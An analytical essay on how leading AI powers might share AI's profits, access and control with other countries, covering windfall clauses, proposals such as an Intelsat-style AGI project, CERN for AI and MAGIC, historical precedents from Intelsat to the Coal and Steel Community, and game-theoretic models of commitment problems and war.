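In one worked example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit.

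If ten billion people shared that money equally, each would get about $49 a year. This would matter a great deal to the very poor but do little to reassure a rival state. A country with a tenth of the world's people would receive about $49 billion, while the company kept more than $4.5 trillion before tax.

The 1 per cent band is meant to get companies used to paying. It also lets the recipients test their procedures while the sums are small, and gives a court evidence that the company meant to be bound. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company that earned enough to reach the band. Alphabet has since reached it too, with a net profit of about $132 billion in 2025, when world output was about $117 trillion. The 20 per cent rate would begin at annual profits of around $1.2 trillion.

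Profit may be a late sign of the danger that worries other states, because a developer that spends its income on ever larger training runs can report little profit while its technology pulls ahead. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest market value as an alternative trigger for payment, since a company can hardly lower its own share price without upsetting shareholders. With that trigger, a company might have to pay in a year when it made no profit.

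They sketch three possible recipients of the money. One is a panel of experts from different countries that would fund whatever projects did most for human welfare, and no expert could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. Another is a trust that would hold the money equally for every living person. The third is a fund for applying AI to goals that governments already share, such as better health and less poverty. Neither the expert panel nor the AI fund would guarantee a state a share, and the trust's money would belong to the state's citizens.

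### Why a company might sign, and whether it could back out

A company can cheaply promise to share AI profits while it doesn't know whether it will earn them. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of earning the profits in their example every year from 2060 onwards. Discounting future payments at 10 per cent a year, they put the cost of signing at about $650 million, which was about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

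The benefits, by contrast, would begin at once. Signing might win over customers and help with recruiting, since many AI researchers prefer to work for companies they consider responsible. It might also make governments less likely to seize the company. There is a precedent in the mining company Union Minière, which made huge profits selling uranium from the Belgian Congo for the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

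Signing becomes much more expensive as a windfall gets closer. If the company had a 20 per cent chance of the same profits starting in ten years, the cost under the same formula would be about $340 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised this problem and called their project time-sensitive. In 2026, the companies with the best chance of a windfall therefore have far more to lose by signing than they did in 2020.

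The legal case for the clause also depends on signing early. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors can give to charity if the gift is reasonable and serves the company's interests. A payment of hundreds of billions of dollars might look unreasonable, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge a grant of share options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later made more than $5 billion from them. Directors who signed when a windfall was already likely could not call the expected cost small.

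Once signed, the promise would probably bind the company. American courts often enforce pledges to charities, especially when the charity has relied on them, for example by setting up an organisation to hand out the money. Shareholders would have about three years from the signing to challenge the promise. A company might try to avoid paying by moving profits to a subsidiary, but the contract could cover subsidiaries too. If the company sold its AI to one that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit.

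A rival government would have less protection than this suggests. The company's contract would be with the organisation that distributes the money, so the rival might have no right to sue. The host state could tax the profits heavily, because a private contract cannot override tax law. O'Keefe and colleagues also acknowledge that a company earning a windfall might be powerful enough to defeat or corrupt the courts.

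They also acknowledge that the clause would distribute profits from advanced AI but not control over it, and they leave the question of who should control the technology to others. Even if the company paid in shares, the shares would carry no votes.

### What became of the idea

OpenAI came close to adopting a windfall clause, then moved away from it. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns, limiting the earliest investors to one hundred times their investment, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent. By early 2025 it was planning to drop the cap to attract investors, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025). The paper found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to pay out profits above a threshold.

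OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The OpenAI Foundation will get additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That resembles a windfall clause, because it pays only after extraordinary growth. But the shares would go to a single American foundation, and other countries would have no claim on them.

At Anthropic, the promise comes from individuals. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. At the price of November's share offering, that would be about $113 billion, which is large even compared with the $488 billion a year in the worked case. But donors choose their own causes, so a foreign government worried about Anthropic's growth can't count on receiving any of it.

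### Sharing resources, access or money

A windfall clause pays out only if a company succeeds on a vast scale. Dennis and colleagues consider what leaders could share before then and sort the options into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money.

The resources include chips, cloud computing, data, training for engineers and information about how to build models. With enough of them, a country can make AI for its own languages, crops and diseases, and depend less on foreign companies. But one resource alone may be of little use, since a data centre needs people who can run it. In the interview *Sam Manning on Benefits Sharing in the Context of AI* (Frazier, Manning and Patja, 2024), Manning adds that spreading the most advanced chips equally around the world would probably not suit everyone, because not every country wants to train its own frontier model.

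Some resources are easier for the giver to take back than others. A cloud provider can cut off a customer immediately, but nobody can easily recover chips already delivered or make engineers forget what they have learned. The giver's main risk is that the recipient will build a competing system or a dangerous one. Cloud companies can reduce that risk by checking what customers use their computers for, but the recipient then has to work under foreign supervision.

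A recipient with access to finished systems avoids the enormous cost of training them, and can use them in hospitals and schools or build its own products on top of them. But many people would need help to pay. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people also had no reliable internet connection. Governments could subsidise access, and companies could charge less in poorer countries.

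The owner can cut off people who use models on its servers, but it cannot recall published weights. It therefore has a reason to keep its most capable models on its own servers, since its main worry is misuse, such as cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons. Commercial access also excludes some of the states that matter most here. In January 2025, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

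Money is the most flexible of the three, because a government can spend it on AI or on something it needs more, such as clean water. Dennis and colleagues suggest that companies could pay it directly, or that governments could tax AI profits and increase their foreign aid. A group of governments could also buy shares in AI companies and pass on the dividends, an international version of the AI bond proposed for Britain.

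The giver can stop future payments, though it cannot recover past ones, and sharing cash is less directly dangerous than sharing chips or models. Persuading voters to pay may be the harder problem. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid, and only five of 31 countries exceeded that in 2023.

A recipient is most secure with things the giver can't take back, such as chips, published weights and trained engineers. These are also the most likely to help it compete with the giver, so a leader who wants to stay ahead will prefer to offer server access and yearly payments, which protect a fearful rival least.

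### Trading benefits for restraint

A leader could also offer benefits in exchange for something it wants. Cullen O'Keefe, who led the work on the windfall clause, proposed such a bargain in 2024, called "Chips for Peace". He took the idea from Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology while trying to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. A coalition, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and keep dangerous systems from spreading. Members would share benefits to make up for the costs of regulation.

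Safety rules should be the easiest concession to get in exchange for a share of AI profits or access. A country without a leading AI company gives up little by accepting common standards, and it might welcome cheap access to good models in return. Access is a poor guarantee for a rival because the leader can withdraw it, but that same risk gives allies who join a reason to keep complying.

Non-proliferation burdens some countries more than others. The supply chain for AI chips runs through the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and the United States needs their cooperation to keep advanced chips from its rivals. Their companies lose sales as a result. Payments can make up for much of this loss, which is mostly financial, but they would not protect these countries from retaliation by China.

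Paying a country to give up its own advanced AI programme would be much harder. Dennis and colleagues think a state might gain more from shared benefits than from an uncertain race, if it believed the promise to share them. But a programme also gives a government a means of defence and bargaining power, and payments replace only the income.

Suppose the United States offered China $500 billion a year, slightly more than the whole payment in the windfall clause example, to close its AI programme. China might be tempted if it expected to lose the race anyway. But it would be giving up its best means of making the United States keep the deal. After a few years, its researchers would have moved to other work and its chips would be out of date. If the United States then stopped paying, China would have to start again against an opponent that had continued to improve.

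The two governments could begin with a pause, which would let China keep its laboratories and restart them if the payments stopped. This would help at first, but the field moves fast, so a paused programme would fall further behind every month and the right to restart it would become less valuable. To keep the offer attractive for longer, the United States would probably have to share power as well as money, for example by giving China defensive technology or a say in how the United States uses its own AI systems.

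Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States were far ahead of everyone else in AI, it could share benefits with its competitors to reassure them about their basic economic and security interests. They expect this to be politically harder and riskier than sharing with friendly countries. Paying governments to stop their AI programmes could also backfire, because a country without one would have a reason to start one so that it could be paid to stop.

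Such offers are more promising for countries with smaller programmes. Dennis and colleagues list France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose companies were also pursuing frontier AI in early 2025. One of these governments might accept money and good access if it doubted that its companies could ever catch up. Money may therefore persuade some countries to give up their programmes, but probably only the ones that the leader is least worried about.

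### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have both endorsed the principle of sharing AI's benefits. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI that also called for helping developing countries gain access to the technology. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity in those countries. Each government co-sponsored the other's text. Neither resolution is binding or requires anyone to pay.

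Later UN agreements have mostly created forums for discussion. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments agreed to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In August 2025, the General Assembly set out how the dialogue would work and created a scientific panel to advise it. Dennis and colleagues thought the dialogue could become a forum for negotiating benefit-sharing, but warned that UN processes often move too slowly to keep up with AI.

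In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, governments including the United States and China endorsed a declaration that included a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI. At the same summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build AI capacity. The fund would depend on voluntary contributions, and its total is less than 1 per cent of the yearly payment in the windfall clause example.

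Governments have also made separate pledges. In 2023, Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation joined African partners in an £80 million programme for Africa. In 2024, the US-led Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI announced $100 million for developing countries. Under its Global AI Governance Initiative, China promises help with infrastructure and access to Chinese AI products. In these schemes, the two leading AI powers offer benefits to third countries, often in competition with each other, but neither offers the other a share of its gains.

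A treaty that promised payments would have to specify who pays, how much, to whom, and what happens if the payer defaults. O'Keefe and colleagues at least drafted a formula for a private contract. The UN resolutions and the New Delhi declaration contain nothing comparable, so a government that feared American growth could not use them to claim money.

### Dependence on the giver

Wiaterek and Snoeij argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that sharing may strengthen the countries that already dominate AI. They compare it to foreign aid, which rich states have long used to win influence. AI could give them even more influence because few other countries can supply it. Poorer countries would have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, and might end up without control over the technology or a real say in how it develops.

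The danger grows as a country comes to rely on what it receives. A government might run its hospitals and tax offices on a foreign model, and the supplier's government could then threaten to cut off access to force a change in an unrelated policy. Dennis and colleagues describe another form of pressure, in which a leader restricts trade in a technology and then offers to relax the restriction as if this were a gift. The leader could also attach conditions, such as a ban on developing competing models.

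Supporters of sharing can reply that poorer countries will depend on foreign AI anyway, because most will buy it if nobody gives it to them. The terms of the arrangement can then make them more or less independent. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet connections and electronic infrastructure, which remain useful if the relationship ends. Open models and training for local engineers also remain useful, and India is already using open models to develop its own applications.

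Recipients can also bargain. Wiaterek and Snoeij, who support sharing but want it to be fairer, point out that India is OpenAI's second-largest market and an important one for Google. India might use this to demand access to frontier systems and the means to build its own, and other countries could negotiate as a group.

This reply works best when several suppliers offer AI of similar quality. A country that can switch from an American model to a Chinese one, or to an open model on its own computers, has some protection against threats from any one supplier. If one leader pulled far ahead, the alternatives would be much worse, and threatening to leave would give a country much less leverage. Recipients would therefore be most dependent when one leader is far ahead, which is the situation sharing is supposed to make safe.

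## Joint projects that share control as well as returns

A country that depends on another's AI could ask for a say in running it, as well as better terms of supply. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that countries other than the United States and China must choose between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy their data or cut them off. If they avoid those systems, they fall behind in productivity, science and military strength. A share of the profits solves neither problem. Iran part-owned Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company in France, but got no enriched uranium from it.

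Supporters of joint projects therefore want each partner to have a vote or a key, which they expect to constrain the leading country more than a promise of money would. The proposals differ on which countries would take part and on whether the partners could physically stop the system if the host ignored their votes.

### An "Intelsat for AGI"

The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. It copies Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. Forethought published the plan unfinished and does not expect to continue the work, and the author is sure that many of the specifics are wrong.

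Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, have essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips. Other countries and very large companies could buy shares later, and the plan encourages China to do so. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes the United States would refuse to include it. It also leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance in chipmaking, to make China more likely to join.

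Members would finance the project in proportion to their shares:

| Shareholder | Share of the equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 per cent |
| The other eight founders together | 15 per cent |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10 per cent |
| Later members, including companies | Up to 23 per cent, sold in stages |

Each country that provided more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a seat on the board. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, while companies would receive profits but no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

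Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the AGI, what limits to put on the values it learns, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. The board would also need two thirds to exclude a would-be member, judge whether an outsider is in good standing, enforce the project's agreements or amend the treaty. The plan's main text also requires two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

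It would let any four of the smaller founders block a major decision. Without it, they would have very little power, because blocking a decision takes more than a third of the votes and they have 15 per cent between them. The United States might even reach two thirds of the votes on its own under the draft treaty. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent of the equity set aside for later members, only the other 77 per cent could carry votes, and the American 52 per cent would be 67.5 per cent of that.

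Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) limits other countries' influence to a few decisions, to make the United States more willing to join and to keep the project from being slowed by bureaucracy. The United States would run the project from day to day and could block any major decision. Half the project's computing power would be on American soil. Forethought suggests Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as contractors.

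The plan also has physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take everything. The other half of the computing power would be in the other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so nobody could unlock them unless six founders agreed.

In a footnote, Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches. Each founder could instead own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy its own. This would be a much weaker check. If the fractions matched the founders' investments, the United States would own more than three quarters of the chips.

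The United States would have several reasons to agree to the plan. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and partners could help pay for it. They could also supply researchers and guarantee American developers first claim on advanced chips. If the United States refused, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines that print those chips, or to sell them to China. Forethought admits that many such threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed that AGI was close and that missing out might leave them powerless.

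The plan's author has become more doubtful about it since writing it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up software research only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI safe. Either would weaken the case for such an unusual institution.

### What a rival outside the project would get

A country that did not join could still be in good standing if it showed that it had not trained any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's permission, and if it did not launch cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, some equity, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate the country's sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with all other non-members.

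Each country's equity would be small. Half of the 10 per cent pool would go to countries in equal amounts and the other half in proportion to population. If every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9 per cent of the project and Russia about 0.1 per cent.

In exchange, China would give up its most advanced AI work while its main rival's project trained models three or even ten times larger than anyone would otherwise have built. Forethought wants the larger training runs so that the project is far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. To Beijing, a project with that lead would look like the American-led bloc that Davidson thinks could outgrow the rest of the world. The project's members would also decide whether China was in good standing, and China would have no way to enforce the promise about its sovereignty.

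The smaller founders might give China some indirect protection, since four of them could refuse to deploy a model they thought would start a war. But all eight are American allies, and Germany, Japan and South Korea host American troops. The eight would probably restrain the United States when their own interests were at risk, which would not always help China.

China would have more influence as a member, though still not much. If it bought the entire 23 per cent available to later members, it would have a board seat and almost a quarter of the profits. But it could block a major decision only with the support of others holding another 10 per cent or so of the votes, and it would have no say under the founders' rule.

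The plan therefore does much more for American allies who fear dependence than for a rival who fears defeat. Forethought partly recognises this, listing a greater risk of racing or conflict as a disadvantage of its plan compared with a UN-led project, which would be more likely to include China. It still prefers its own plan because it thinks a UN project is less feasible and would require more concessions to authoritarian governments.

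### Who could stop a CERN for AI or MAGIC?

Some Europeans would rather build their own system than share an American one. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, at a cost of €30–35 billion over its first three years. The name refers to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. The new institution's members would be countries in the European Union and the European Economic Area, joined by trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

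A board of political representatives would have to approve any significant expansion or release of the institution's models. Votes might depend partly on how much each country paid, and major decisions would need a supermajority. An executive director would run the institution and could dismiss the other directors. In practice, the director and the countries hosting the computers could stop the system or repurpose it, and the board could replace the director. The United States and China would have no vote and no way to stop the system, and Europe would gain no way to stop American or Chinese systems.

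Abecassis and colleagues make a similar case for a wider group of countries, which they call AI "bridge powers". They argue that training is a large fixed cost that countries can split, and that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But in October 2025, the United States had nearly fourteen times as much AI computing power as the rest of the G7 combined. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* forecasts that five American technology companies will make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers can come close to that.

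Whether such a project is feasible depends on how expensive the most advanced models become. Abecassis and colleagues cite projections that the leading training run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion, and the computers about $21 billion. A group of rich countries could afford that, but almost certainly not the $1 trillion that Forethought says a run will cost by the end of the decade. Abecassis and colleagues hope that new methods will let the group compete without matching American spending, as the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to doing.

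The European Commission has started a smaller programme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Centre for Future Generations' *Raise the bar submission* describes it as a possible research hub for a CERN for AI. The Science|Business opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of a real CERN.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a consortium that would include the United States, its rival China and other countries. Signatories would ban all advanced AI development except at one highly secure facility that they would support together. The paper suggests a neutral site such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Researchers there would work on safer designs before more capable ones, and would stop if they could not prove a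 system safe. Signatories would share the benefits equitably, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medicines. The related paper *Taking control* (2023) adds that the facility would resume risky work only after world leaders and AI experts judged it safe.

MAGIC's staff could physically stop its system, and the host country could do so by cutting off the power. A great power could try to seize the site, where everything would be in one place. But neither the United States nor China would start with the system on its own territory, which is an advantage over Forethought's plan. Each would also know that the other had agreed to stop competing.

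That agreement is the hardest part to achieve, and Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately don't address whether it is politically feasible. The signatories would have to make cloud companies block large training runs, and eventually control the supply of chips. In 2023, the paper suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the threshold Forethought chose three years later. To adopt the older limit now, countries would have to ban the kind of training their leading companies depend on.

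### How the original Intelsat shared control

In 1964 the United States had a large technical lead in communications satellites and could have built a network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) finds that the country shared the project mainly to win support abroad during the Cold War. American officials also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise create a monopoly serving only rich countries.

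The members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to what they paid. HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the British government's printing of the treaty, gives the American share as 61 per cent. Britain had 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany each had 6.1 per cent. Each member's votes matched its share. Newcomers could take no more than 17 per cent in total, which kept the American share just above half.

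Even so, the United States could not decide everything alone. On fourteen subjects, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, a decision needed the votes of the largest member, the United States, plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If members could not agree on certain urgent matters within sixty days, the extra votes required fell to 8.5 points, and the United States could proceed with those three countries even if all of Europe objected.

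Intelsat's partners had a share of the network and some votes, but the United States kept physical control. An American company, COMSAT, managed the satellites, and no other member could yet put one into orbit for the project. Members could use inventions from the project's contracts without paying royalties, but the treaty excluded anything to do with rockets and launches. The same rockets could carry nuclear warheads.

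The first treaty was temporary, and the Europeans accepted it partly because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later. They were right, and the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) limited any one governor on the board to 40 per cent of the votes. It also let a decision pass if all but three governors supported it, however many votes those three held, so the others could overrule the United States. COMSAT lost its role as manager over the following years.

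This kind of renegotiation may not work for AGI. Forethought's draft treaty would also be temporary, lasting until five years after the arrival of AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. American dominance in satellites shrank as other countries caught up, but AGI might increase the leader's dominance. If so, the United States would enter the second negotiation in a stronger position than it had in the first.

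Intelsat was also an agreement among friendly countries at first. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small and posed little threat to Americans, but a rival that stayed out of an AGI project might be much more dangerous.

### The atomic plans of 1946

After the Second World War, the United States considered sharing control of atomic energy with its main rival, the Soviet Union. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, released a report by a group of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the group. The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspectors could not prevent a war if countries kept their own uranium plants and competed to build more. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that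 would control uranium and thorium supplies and run the dangerous plants itself. Countries could continue safer work, such as medical research, under licence from the authority.

The report also considered what would happen if a country seized the plants on its own territory. The authority would spread its plants around the world so that other countries would have some too. A seizure would clearly warn the other countries, and they would have time to respond before the country that seized the plants could make bombs. Forethought's plan to divide data centres among the founders follows similar logic.

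Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's representative, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He added that countries that broke the rules should face swift punishment, and that the permanent members of the Security Council should not be able to veto that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, and the details of enforcement would follow. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. It expected the United States and its friends to have a majority in the new authority, and it did not want foreigners to inspect or run part of its economy. During the transition, the Americans would have had the bombs and the knowledge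 of how to make more. In August 1945 Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, so he may not have intended to accept any plan that stopped it.

The UN's atomic commission approved the American proposal at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The United States had kept physical control throughout. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

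The proposal offered far more than dividends or a minority vote, but it still failed, partly because the rival had to open its territory and stop its programme while the leader kept its weapons. An AI treaty that required China to stop training large models before it had any control over American ones would have the same problem. MAGIC would at least require both countries to stop at the same time.

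### Coal and steel

France feared Germany after 1945 partly because of its economic growth. German heavy industry had supplied two invasions in thirty years, and by 1950 it was recovering quickly. France could have tried to keep limits on German production, but its allies wanted West Germany to recover. On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority, which he said would make war between them "materially impossible".

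France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951. Its High Authority could tax production, fine companies, block mergers and require firms to disclose their investment plans. No country could supply more than two of the Authority's nine members. Companies and governments kept ownership of the mines and steelworks, and each government could still have seized those on its own territory by force. The High Authority had no soldiers to prevent this, but any member would have found it hard to build up an arms industry in secret.

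West Germany, a former enemy, joined the European Coal and Steel Community on equal terms. It gained more control over its industry than it had under the occupying powers, which had limited its steel output. France gained information about German production and a legal say over it. Neither country had to rely on the treaty alone, because American, British and French troops were still in West Germany, which had no army until 1955.

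The Community is the most encouraging of these cases for people who want to share control with a fast-growing rival. But West Germany, the country France feared, was weak when it signed, and the United States, a much stronger ally, protected both countries. No outside power could protect China and the United States from each other in the same way. The United States also leads in AI, so it would have to accept limits at the height of its strength.

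### Slowness, leaks and deadlock

Joint projects take time to set up. Intelsat's first treaty came two years after the American law that authorised it. Members hoped a permanent agreement would be in force by January 1970, but it did not take effect until February 1973. Bostrom argues that his shareholding model is more practical than projects modelled on CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close.

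Forethought proposes starting with a few allies and a temporary treaty, as Intelsat did, and having a draft treaty ready before a crisis. This would probably save time. But Intelsat's partners accepted American terms quickly because they couldn't build a competing system. The Netherlands and Japan have more to bargain with in AI, so they might hold out for a better deal, and adding China would take longer still.

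Adding partners also adds people who could steal the technology. Hausenloy and colleagues would screen staff, monitor their lives, divide the work into separate compartments and keep the computers off the internet. They cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that this can work, because the US military kept the project's nature secret while employing 130,000 people. The secret was kept from the public, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came with the British team, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

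A joint project could reduce this risk by sharing decisions without sharing every secret. A partner can vote on whether to deploy a model after seeing its test results, without having a copy of the weights. This would satisfy an ally that trusts the tests, but a rival would want its own experts to examine the model, which would give them many more chances to learn how it works.

Votes can also end in deadlock. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up across Europe, the High Authority asked for emergency powers to limit production, but the member governments refused. An AI project might need to make such a decision within days. To limit deadlock, Forethought would leave most decisions to a simple majority, which in practice means the United States. Intelsat had its sixty-day rule for the same purpose.

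Both solutions avoid deadlock by reducing the partners' power. The partners could instead decide in advance what happens when they disagree. If the rule is that training stops unless enough members approve the next stage, a deadlock delays progress but does not create a new danger inside the project. The delay does give outsiders time to catch up, so this rule works best when the project has a long lead or the outsiders have stopped too.

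The kill switches raise the same question, because Forethought says that every founder's leadership would have access to them but not how many founders must act together. If one is enough, New Zealand, or a hacker who stole its codes, could shut down a trillion-dollar project. If all nine must agree, the United States could block any use of the switches against it. The number would therefore have to be between two and eight.

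### Keys that several countries must turn

A host government could ignore the votes, send in police and take over the data centres, but it would gain less by doing so if control of the hardware were shared. An earlier example of joint control is the American Thor missiles that Britain operated from the late 1950s until 1963, which needed a British officer's key to launch and an American officer's key to arm the nuclear warhead.

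The mathematics for dividing a digital key is also well established. Forethought suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing, after the cryptographer Adi Shamir, who published it in 1979. Suppose the project encrypts the weights with a key, *S*, and wants any six of the nine founders to be able to recover it. A computer chooses five random numbers, *a₁* to *a₅*, and forms the equation:

*f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵*

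It gives the first founder the value of *f(1)*, the second the value of *f(2)*, and so on, then erases everything else. Each value is a point on a curve. Any six points are enough to work out the whole curve and therefore *S*, which is its value when *x* is zero. Five points reveal nothing, because for every possible value of *S* there is a curve that passes through them. (In practice the computer uses whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, which makes this exactly true.)

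ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, already uses a similar arrangement. It needs at least three of seven designated people to unlock the master key that protects that system. An AGI project could adopt the method now, but the founders would first have to decide whether unlocking the weights should always require the United States' share. With equal shares, six of the eight other founders could unlock the weights without the United States. If its share were always required, the United States could lock everyone else out.

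Splitting the key protects stored weights much better than weights in use. A data centre has to decrypt the model to run it, and half the data centres would be in the United States. In principle, several parties could run a model together without any of them seeing the whole of it, but this is extremely slow. In 2023 researchers reported that it took about five minutes to generate one token, usually a word or part of one, with a model of seven billion weights. Newer methods are faster but still far from practical for training the largest models.

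Some Nvidia chips have a feature called confidential computing, which is meant to stop even the owner of a machine from reading the data inside it. It can protect model weights from a dishonest employee or a hacker, but a government that controls the building can also tamper with the hardware. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could steal the secret credentials the server uses to prove that it is secure.

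Designers could also build a system like Bostrom's signed messages into each chip, with a lock that stops the chip from working unless enough countries keep renewing its licence. The signatures are easy to produce with existing cryptography, but the lock has to be very hard to remove. Researchers have published designs for such chips, but there is no public sign that anyone is mass-producing them. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could use them too. New chips take years to develop, and the millions already in data centres would have no such lock.

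The United States would have a further advantage over its partners because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. Unless the partners could inspect the design and the software, they would have to trust that the US government had not ordered a secret way around the lock.

In 2026, the simplest form of joint control is still to put the computers in different countries. Each host can then cut the power to its machines or destroy them, without needing a new kind of chip. If the United States seized its half, it would lose access to the other half, but it would keep the American contractors' staff and their knowledge of how to build the system, so it could start training a replacement at once. The partners would gain some warning and perhaps a few months. They could use their own half of the computers in that time only if they also had the weights and people who knew how to run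 them.

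## The case that a rising AI power cannot bind itself to keep sharing

A country that has a vote, a key or half the data centres can still lose them if the leader becomes strong enough to take them. Sceptics think every form of sharing has this weakness because of the commitment problem, even if nobody is bluffing. Their argument comes from research on the causes of war, most of which predates modern AI.

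### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so some settlement would nearly always leave both better off than fighting. If one state has an 80 per cent chance of winning a disputed territory, the two could divide it four to one and avoid the destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states do not always do this. One of his answers is that they hide or exaggerate their strength and so misjudge each other. The other is that even states that agree about who is stronger and what each side wants may fight because nobody can force them to keep a deal.

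He compares such states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. They would agree to leave each other alone if a sheriff could enforce the agreement, but without one, neither can trust the other.

People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate without an enforcer, because anyone who cheats will suffer for it later. Fearon points out that this doesn't work for the gunslingers, since a dead man cannot retaliate. A state that had fallen far behind in AI would have a similar problem. It could stop cooperating with a leader that broke its word, but by then the leader might not need its cooperation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to AI and concludes that the risk of war is significant before one state develops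 superintelligence.

### How fast is too fast

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how quickly power has to shift for bargaining to fail. In his model, two states divide a stream of benefits, which he calls pies, and one pie arrives in each period. Either state can go to war at any time to win all the future pies, though the war destroys some of them. Both states know everything about each other. State 1 is the one whose power is growing, so it corresponds to the leader in AI, and state 2 is its rival. Bargaining is certain to fail if:

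*δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]*

*M₁(t)* and *M₂(t)* are what the leader and the rival can each expect to secure by force if they fight in period *t*. *M₁(t+1)* is what the leader could secure by force one period later. *B* is the value of all the pies, present and future. The discount factor, *δ*, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a benefit in the next period is worth compared with the same benefit now.

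The left side is how much power shifts to the leader in one period, and the right side is how much the two states together save by not fighting. If the shift is larger, the rival does better by attacking at once.

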